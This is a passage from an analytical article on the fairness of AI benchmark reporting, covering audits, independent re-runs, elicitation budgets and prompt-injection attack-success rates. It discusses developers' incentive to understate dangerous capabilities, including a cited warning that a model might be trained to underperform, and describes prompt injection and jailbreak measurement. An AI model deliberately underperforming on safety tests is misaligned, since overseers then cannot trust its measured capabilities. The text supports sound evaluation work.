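These figures probably overstate what a campaign of real prompts would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 battles, so a model's results in its best language may be partly luck, and copying those battles thousands of times magnifies the effect of that luck. New Hungarian prompts would probably favour the Reka model less. They also didn't try to influence the live site, whose main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and they found that the number of added battles needed grows roughly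 in proportion to the dataset's size.

The mix of prompts can shift just as much without any manipulation. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1 percent of the Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mix, while active models are also scored on the new one. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through such a shift changed the final ranking of the whole group.

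Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that one common kind of prompt can't dominate the ranking. Somebody would still have to define the groups, and a ranking that gives Hungarian as much weight as English would be a poor guide for most customers. Arena limits repetition by discarding most copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes. It also publishes rankings for particular kinds of prompt. In November 2025, it added one for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5 percent of all prompts, and eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. These rankings help customers with specific needs, but they also give developers more to choose from when announcing a first place.

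## Audits and independent re-runs

Grok 3, Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra became well-known cases because somebody noticed a problem, so they can't show how common such problems are. Audits and re-runs cover published results more evenly. An audit checks whether evaluators disclose enough for others to repeat a test, and a re-run checks whether repeating it gives the same score.

### How often evaluators disclose their settings

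In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result included the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens and, for agent tests, also the harness, the plan of the run and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of these details. The token limit was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. The plan and limits of the run were both missing from every agent result.

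Developers' records were less complete than those of outside evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic fields, and the developers' records contained 0.0 percent.

These figures describe records in a database, which may omit settings that the evaluators did publish. The results came from a community repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers contribute to it, and programs convert test logs and copy public leaderboards into a common format. In May 2026, 71 percent of its records came from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and 12 percent from Hugging Face. The audit analysed about half as many results as the repository held, so its mix of sources may differ. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge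 that it over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and that it misses any result nobody contributed.

A developer's test settings can get lost on the way into this repository. One of its sources is LLM Stats, which collects scores from many places. The program that imports them keeps each score, a link to its origin and the model's price, but Batzner and colleagues mention no test settings among the imported details. If a developer stated the token limit in a footnote and the import missed it, the audit would count the limit as undisclosed. Developers do disclose some settings, since the footnotes to recent launch tables describe effort levels, tools and numbers of runs. The 0.0 percent figure means only that someone relying on the repository alone couldn't repeat their tests.

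The 96.5 percent figure also depends on which fields the check requires. The check faults a result for not reporting temperature even when the model doesn't let users set one, as with Claude Opus 5. It also passes a question-and-answer result that reports only two fields, even if the evaluator never disclosed the prompt or the reasoning effort.

Studies based on the original documents avoid the import problem, and they also find large gaps. *Frontier Lag*, one such study, found that about 1 percent of academic evaluations disclosed their full configuration. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open models. In 22 of them, the developers had taken some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Developers re-ran the rival models under a single setup in only eight, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Language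 models coded the reports and a program checked their quotations, but no human has checked the results. The sample also excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, which are the least documented.

Researchers who test every model themselves can still make an unfair comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They found that the papers' scores for the untrained models were well below scores published elsewhere, so the results did not support the reported improvements. Checking only the trained models' scores would not have revealed this problem.

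Of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, according to a review by Bean and colleagues described in The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*. Without an error margin, a reader can't tell whether a re-run that scores three points lower contradicts the original.

### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

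Epoch AI tested whether developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, agree with independent ones. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model on which it had run the benchmark itself. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
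|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Even Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena score belonged to a different version, came within three points. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare and found no sign that developers had used majority votes to raise these scores.

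The test could reliably detect only large exaggerations. With a standard error of 3 points, a difference has to exceed 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 points, to be significant. If a developer's score were 3 points too high, roughly what the best of ten configurations added in the earlier example, the test would detect it only 17 percent of the time. The exaggeration would have to reach 8.4 points for an 80 percent chance of detection.

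This error margin is also wider than the comparison needs, because most of it reflects uncertainty about which questions are in the benchmark, and Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so the randomness of the model's answers adds less than one point of error. The main remaining uncertainty is the noise in the developer's own score, which outsiders can't calculate unless the developer says how many times it ran the test.

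On average, the seven scores that developers reported were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If the seven differences are independent, the standard error of this average is about 1 point, so a typical exaggeration of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Six of the seven scores were higher, and chance alone would produce at least six about one time in sixteen. The developers' scores may therefore be slightly too high, or Epoch AI's setup may have made its own scores slightly too low.

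The table includes only one model per developer, so it leaves out a counterexample. Anthropic claimed 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. It attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says it couldn't find the exact cause because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

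### Why the audit found more disagreement

Reuel and colleagues also compared different organisations' scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, with a much less reassuring result. They flagged a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 181 groups of scores they could compare, 94 (52 percent) exceeded this limit.

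The audit also gives a disagreement rate of 7.2 percent, which is lower because it has a different denominator. Only 1.8 percent of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, or about 900, had results from more than one party. In 7.2 percent of these, or about 65, at least one metric exceeded the limit. But the 181 groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so more than 700 of the 900 pairs apparently had no scores on a shared metric, and the 7.2 percent figure includes them as if they agreed. Among pairs whose scores could be compared, the disagreement rate is at least 65 out of 181, or 36 percent. The 94 groups outnumber the 65 pairs because one pair can have several metrics.

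A 5-point gap can also arise by chance, which the limit doesn't account for. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, solving two more raises a score by 6.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, two runs of a model that averages 80 percent could differ by more than 5 points as often as one time in five. On a benchmark with several thousand questions, a 4-point gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference in settings, but the audit wouldn't flag it.

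Some of the 94 disagreements may come from mismatched records. The repository's sources use different names for the same thing, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match them. In a sample, it correctly matched 98.3 percent of models but only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. They warn that merging two different benchmarks would create false disagreements. One disagreement they cite is over GPT-5 on MATH-500, where scores range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it could arise if a source's results on the larger MATH benchmark, from which MATH-500's 500 problems were selected, were mixed in. They also cite Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where Hugging Face reports 20.9 percent and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

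The Llama example also includes no score from Meta. A disagreement in the audit can be between two outsiders, so the 52 percent doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate.

Epoch AI found much more agreement than the audit did, and neither the 5-point limit nor chance explains the difference. The largest gap in Epoch AI's table is 2.8 points, so none of its eight models would have exceeded the audit's limit. If half of all such comparisons exceeded it, the probability of finding none in eight would be one in 256. Epoch AI compared selected models on one simple test with a documented setup, while the audit compared whatever scores the repository contained. The audit's data on MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, look closer to Epoch AI's result. Only six of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from at least two sources exceeded the limit, although some of the others may have had no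 shared metric to compare.

### Re-runs of tests with tools and large budgets

Larger gaps appear when the evaluator controls more of the configuration. The best-known example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on FrontierMath. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of the problems, when most rival models scored around 2 percent. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Current models score far higher than both figures, but the case is still useful because so many possible explanations for the gap came to light.

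Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the 25 percent to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The model had also changed. *Behind the Numbers* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation said the public o3 "is a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version used less computing power than the earlier one the foundation had tested.

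The benchmark had also grown from 180 problems to 290, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25 percent of the original set solved 45 problems. If the new set kept all the old problems and the model solved none of the added ones, it would still score 15.5 percent.

Gülen adds that OpenAI's published results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10 percent, but the headline figure came from a model and a compute budget that customers never received.

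OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32 percent of the problems at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent with its own harness. Epoch AI again said OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing time or a different set of problems, and wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods." A re-run can reveal such a gap, but tracing its cause requires both configurations.

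A more recent re-run by the US government covers both kinds of test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published its evaluation of the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. It used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to check that its setup worked. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. But the difference is sometimes small. CAISI measured 79 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic had reported 80.8, and two runs of the same setup could easily differ by that much.

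DeepSeek's own report and CAISI's still reach different conclusions. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
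| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matches Claude Opus 4.6 on the first benchmark but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. A developer's scores can therefore all be accurate and still give too favourable an impression, and repeating the published tests wouldn't reveal this. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But it developed PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself, and another reasonable selection could lead to a different result. The Decoder points out that CAISI describes a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index shows a roughly constant one.

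Agreement on GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence about today's launch tables than it was in 2025. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests, and six of the nine tests in its current index use tools. Tests that use tools are often small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. Randomness across runs of the same 66 tasks can give the score a standard error of up to 3.6 points. For a developer who ran each task once, it could be 6.2 points. Two honest scores could therefore differ by more than 5 points even with the same configuration.

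Outsiders check results on agent benchmarks least often. Reuel and colleagues found that only the developer's score was available for 15.1 percent of these results, compared with 0.8 percent of results on safety benchmarks.

### When the outside evaluator's score is misleading

A lower third-party score doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated, because mistakes in the third party's evaluation, such as faulty hosting or overly strict grading, can also lower the score. Epoch AI gives an example of strict grading from its own GPQA Diamond results. Three older open models scored between 13 and 15 percent, although random guessing would score 25 percent. Epoch AI gave no credit for answers in the wrong format, so these scores partly measured whether the models followed its formatting instructions.

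Batzner and colleagues found similar faults when they repeated official tests from Stanford's HELM package. They ran three open models on 14 of its benchmarks and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, all marked as wrong. In the new runs, Pythia produced answers, and a few were correct. On another benchmark, the official run and the repeat used different questions despite having the same settings, because an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Batzner and colleagues could identify these faults only because HELM had published the individual answers as well as the average scores, which would have shown that the results differed but not why.

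Other low scores come from a defensible choice to include fields where safety filters block some tasks. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that these filters had lowered the scores of some leading models on their 206 professional tasks. Their main ranking covers every field and puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent. A second ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters sometimes block a task, and gives partial credit for incomplete work. Kan and colleagues consider either ranking defensible, since a blocked model is less useful to a customer but not necessarily less capable. Because the two rankings differ in both tasks and grading, comparing them doesn't show how many points models lost to the filters. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first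 in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often.

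## Safety tests, where a low score can be the flattering one

When a safety filter blocks a GDPx task, the model loses points, which hurts the developer, but a lower score on a test of dangerous capability can benefit the developer. Such a test might measure whether a model can help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, and a high score can oblige the company to pay for extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how costly these safeguards can be. After OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, it encrypted the model's saved copies and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules. It also added monitoring whenever outside customers use the model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

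A developer can therefore benefit from weak elicitation. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a company with this incentive might even train a model to underperform. Weak elicitation can also be unintentional. Good elicitation takes skilled work and computing time, so a hurried team will tend to get low scores. Engineers look for faults when a score disappoints them, but they have little reason to check whether a broken tool produced a low score they hoped for.

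Companies don't always act on the incentive to score low. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, and a strong hacking score may also attract customers in the security business.

### How much elicitation can change the result

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports on models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, collects cases in which two ways of testing gave very different scores:

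| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR, a nonprofit evaluator) | Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable |

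The critique calls its examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. The DeepMind case also changes what the score means, so it isn't evidence of a better harness. Measuring success over several attempts is more relevant if users can tell which attempt worked, as they often can in AI research. Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, because a model with a 10 percent success rate can probably be improved easily. According to the critique, Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but the original tests couldn't have ruled them out.

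The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured the effect of token budgets more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in a single harness. Each model attempted each task ten times. It could submit answer after answer, and in half of the runs the harness told it whether each one was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the study's limit:

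| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard version) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 percent on them when measured from a budget of 1 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench barely changed, even though its usual budget is tiny. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

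The scoring was generous, because on most benchmarks a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker usually learns from the target system whether an attempt worked, so this rule suits hacking tests better than tests of knowledge.

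Larger token budgets also raise scores on hacking tests substantially. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Criminals could easily afford that, so an evaluator who stops at 2 million tokens can't claim to match a realistic attacker's budget.

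AISI also measures hacking ability by time horizon. A model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. For the strongest models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a company's safeguards applied only from an 8-hour horizon, it could avoid triggering them by testing with the smaller budget.

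AISI used the 2.5-million-token limit in its own earlier research. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness artificially lower success rates, but says they make models comparable. Every model does face the same conditions, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit hides some of the progress between generations. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

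### Refusal and inability

A model scores zero on a dangerous task whether it refuses or can't do it. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has less training in refusing harmful requests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, this version planned simulated political influence campaigns in two scenarios and earned median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. The fully trained versions refused. A score of zero would accurately describe the released model's behaviour but understate its ability, which matters if somebody finds a way around the refusals.

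*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore argues that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards. *FUSE* (2026) proposes reporting the refusal rate next to the severity of the answers a model does give. Expected harm per request is then

(1 − refusal rate) × average severity of the answers given.

Suppose model A refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and the answers it does give average 8 points for severity, while model B refuses 20 percent and its answers average 0.5. Both have an expected harm of 0.4. If attackers got past all refusals and the new answers were as severe as the old ones, A's expected harm would rise to 8 and B's only to 0.5. Readers who saw only the original expected harm would miss this difference.

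### One attack or a hundred

Tests of resistance to attack measure how often someone can make a model misbehave. One common type covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. The result is an attack success rate, and here too a low number makes the developer look good.

The number of attempts matters as much as it does for pass@k, and the same formula applies. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is

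1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1 percent and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A company could truthfully report either 1 percent or 63 percent for the same model.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Published results show how far that is from reality. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic's Opus 5 card:

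| Model | One attempt (%) | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | 2.0 |

The reported rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For the same reason, a benchmark's pass@1 can't be converted into pass@k when its questions vary in difficulty. Opus 5's computer-use test is an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54 percent of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes came from a single scenario, whereas about nine of the 14 would have been breached at least once if every scenario had been equally vulnerable.

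One-attempt and many-attempt rates can rank models differently. In the same test, 7.14 percent of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 when it reasoned first and 6.21 percent when it didn't, so reasoning appeared to make it slightly more vulnerable. Counted by scenario, reasoning appeared to help, because at least one attempt succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios with reasoning and in nine without it. That difference of two scenarios could easily be chance.

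### What the companies report

In spring 2026, the four largest American developers took four different approaches to reporting prompt injection results, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic gave success rates for up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score from its own test of known attacks. Google published no results, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks.

By September, OpenAI's reporting had moved closer to Anthropic's. Both companies' system cards now include a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic's card reports 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's reports 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures still shouldn't be ranked against each other, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, some from a later round of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0 percent in Anthropic's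 card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the choice of attacks, or some other difference in the setup, can shift a model's rate by several points.

The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third of Sol's, which suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better. But the ratios could change with a different set of attacks.

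Turning safeguards on can also erase the difference between two models' scores. Without safeguards, attackers in Anthropic's browser test succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, both rates were zero.

Another pair of figures is nearly identical but not comparable, because the figures come from different tests. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect injections in an internal test using OpenAI's own automated attacker, which means an attack success rate of 0.21 percent. Opus 5's one-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is 0.2 percent.

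The origin of the attacks can affect comparisons even within one company's table. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI notes, those models' lower refusal rates are to be expected, so Astra's advantage over them is partly an effect of how the prompts were selected. OpenAI made half of the prompts with an attacker it hadn't used in training, which checks whether Astra learned to resist only familiar attacks but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. Anthropic similarly warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score wasn't directly comparable with the others because the competition that supplied the attacks had included that model.

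### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify a comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. To check this, an evaluator has to specify what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the test represents, and what resources the attacker has. The second, measurement validity, requires the test to measure those quantities accurately.

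One study that the paper criticises broke the first condition. It reported an 89 percent success rate for its own attack method and 31 percent for an established one. The new method counted as successful if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the old one got a single response. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per response would succeed 98 percent of the time in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In their own experiment on an old Llama model, plain harmful requests succeeded 83 percent of the time within 50 tries, close to the 88 percent that another study had reported for its best attack method. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the studies used different judges.

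The judge, usually another AI model, can break the second condition by making different mistakes on different systems. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50 percent of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. For the first system, the judge detects 76 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 percent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. For the second, those shares are 90 and 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second system looks clearly less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Using the same judge for every model therefore isn't enough, even if it is equally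 accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

Poorly chosen requests also undermine validity. One well-known study found success rates above 80 percent for requests about political activities and concluded that OpenAI's models broke the company's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly violated the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model that answered most of them wasn't necessarily unsafe.

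### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests of each other's models for problems such as cooperation with misuse, sabotage and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse.

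According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of the Techzine article, each company had temporary access to the other's models with relaxed safety filters. This similar access made the exercise fairer than Anthropic's later prompt-injection test, in which rivals' safeguards were unknown. Relaxing the filters also let the companies observe the models' own behaviour rather than that of the filters.

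Each company used its own tests. A company's tests probably reflect the faults it has found in its own models, and its staff know better how to set those models up. The results also depended on the kind of test. Techzine lists o4-mini among the models that cooperated more readily with misuse, but ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists it among those that resisted jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible, since a model can resist tricks and still agree to an openly harmful request.

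OpenAI said it was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action", meaning what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Finding a troubling behaviour in a rival's model is useful for that purpose even without a precise comparison. Ranking models would also require matched settings, because Li and colleagues showed in an experiment with alignment benchmarks that changing only the configuration can reverse the order of models.

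### STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test addresses, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. Under elicitation, a report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability. STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a weak test, but readers would be able to see the weakness.

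*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include a full description of elicitation and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Readers therefore couldn't tell how hard the companies had tried to get a high score.

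The choice of question format can hide a model's improvement. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve laboratory problems, OpenAI reported 59 percent for both o3 and the older o1, using a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, the test's developer, required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not break an existing rule.

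Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One expert score came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, a reader whose only comparison is with older Gemini models could easily miss that the new one performs at about expert level.

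The three people who wrote the audit also helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports that companies had published before the standard existed. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so other developers probably disclosed less. The results may not describe reports from late 2026.

Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding some details. In instructions for a review of its Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave three: protecting competitively sensitive information, not drawing attention to ways of misusing a model, and not publishing claims it couldn't yet support. Publishing test questions can also contaminate the training data of later models. The reasons for withholding details are stronger for safety tests than for ordinary benchmarks, because a full account of how testers brought out a dangerous ability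 could help someone else do the same.

The same reasons could shield weak elicitation from criticism. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as an AI safety or security institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) goes further for hacking tests and recommends that independent reviewers receive transcripts of individual runs as well as a description of the elicitation. Reviewers could then see whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it refused or ran out of tokens.

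## Rules for running and reporting a fair comparison

Independent reviewers can examine one developer's test in depth, but a fair comparison needs rules that everyone who publishes a score can follow. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several, each restricting a different design choice. A developer who follows only one rule can often gain the same advantage through a choice that rule doesn't restrict.

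### Disclosing the settings and the number of tries

The simplest rule is to publish the full configuration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the sampling settings and the scoring rules. They should also keep complete logs of what the tested model and any AI grader received and wrote.

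Disclosure leaves developers free to choose any setting, but readers can see the choice and allow for it. Most settings are easy to disclose because the software that runs a test already has them, though publishing full logs could expose a valuable harness or leak the test questions. But developers often omit basic facts. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that in one large database, model providers had named the platform that served their model only 2 percent of the time. A developer can also meet a disclosure rule without telling readers much, for instance by writing "high effort" without giving a token limit.

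Even a complete description of the published run leaves out the other runs. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also asks them to tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. If developers published the number of tries, readers could correct a score for the gain from picking the best run.

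The number of tries depends on what counts as one. A team might leave out a run it stopped halfway because the score looked poor, or the weeks it spent on the previous model writing prompts that it reused for the new one. Counting every run on any of the test's questions, with any model, would cover both cases. But outsiders can't check the count without the developer's logs.

### Equal effort for rival models

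The International Network distinguishes between generation (producing the answers) and grading. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings for generation may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because results from a prompt that works badly with a model are little evidence of its ability. A developer that has tuned a prompt for its own model therefore has to put as much work into tuning one for the rival instead of just reusing the first. It could, for instance, have the same software search through the same number of prompts for each model.

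Tuning on the questions used for the final score adds luck to the result, and the network counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. This split removes most of the gain from luck.

The split makes final scores on small benchmarks less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so only 40 to 59 would remain for the final score. For a model that gets 80 percent, the standard error would rise from just under 3 points to about 5 or 6. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. Evaluators with a small benchmark could instead tune on similar questions from elsewhere and save the whole benchmark for the final run.

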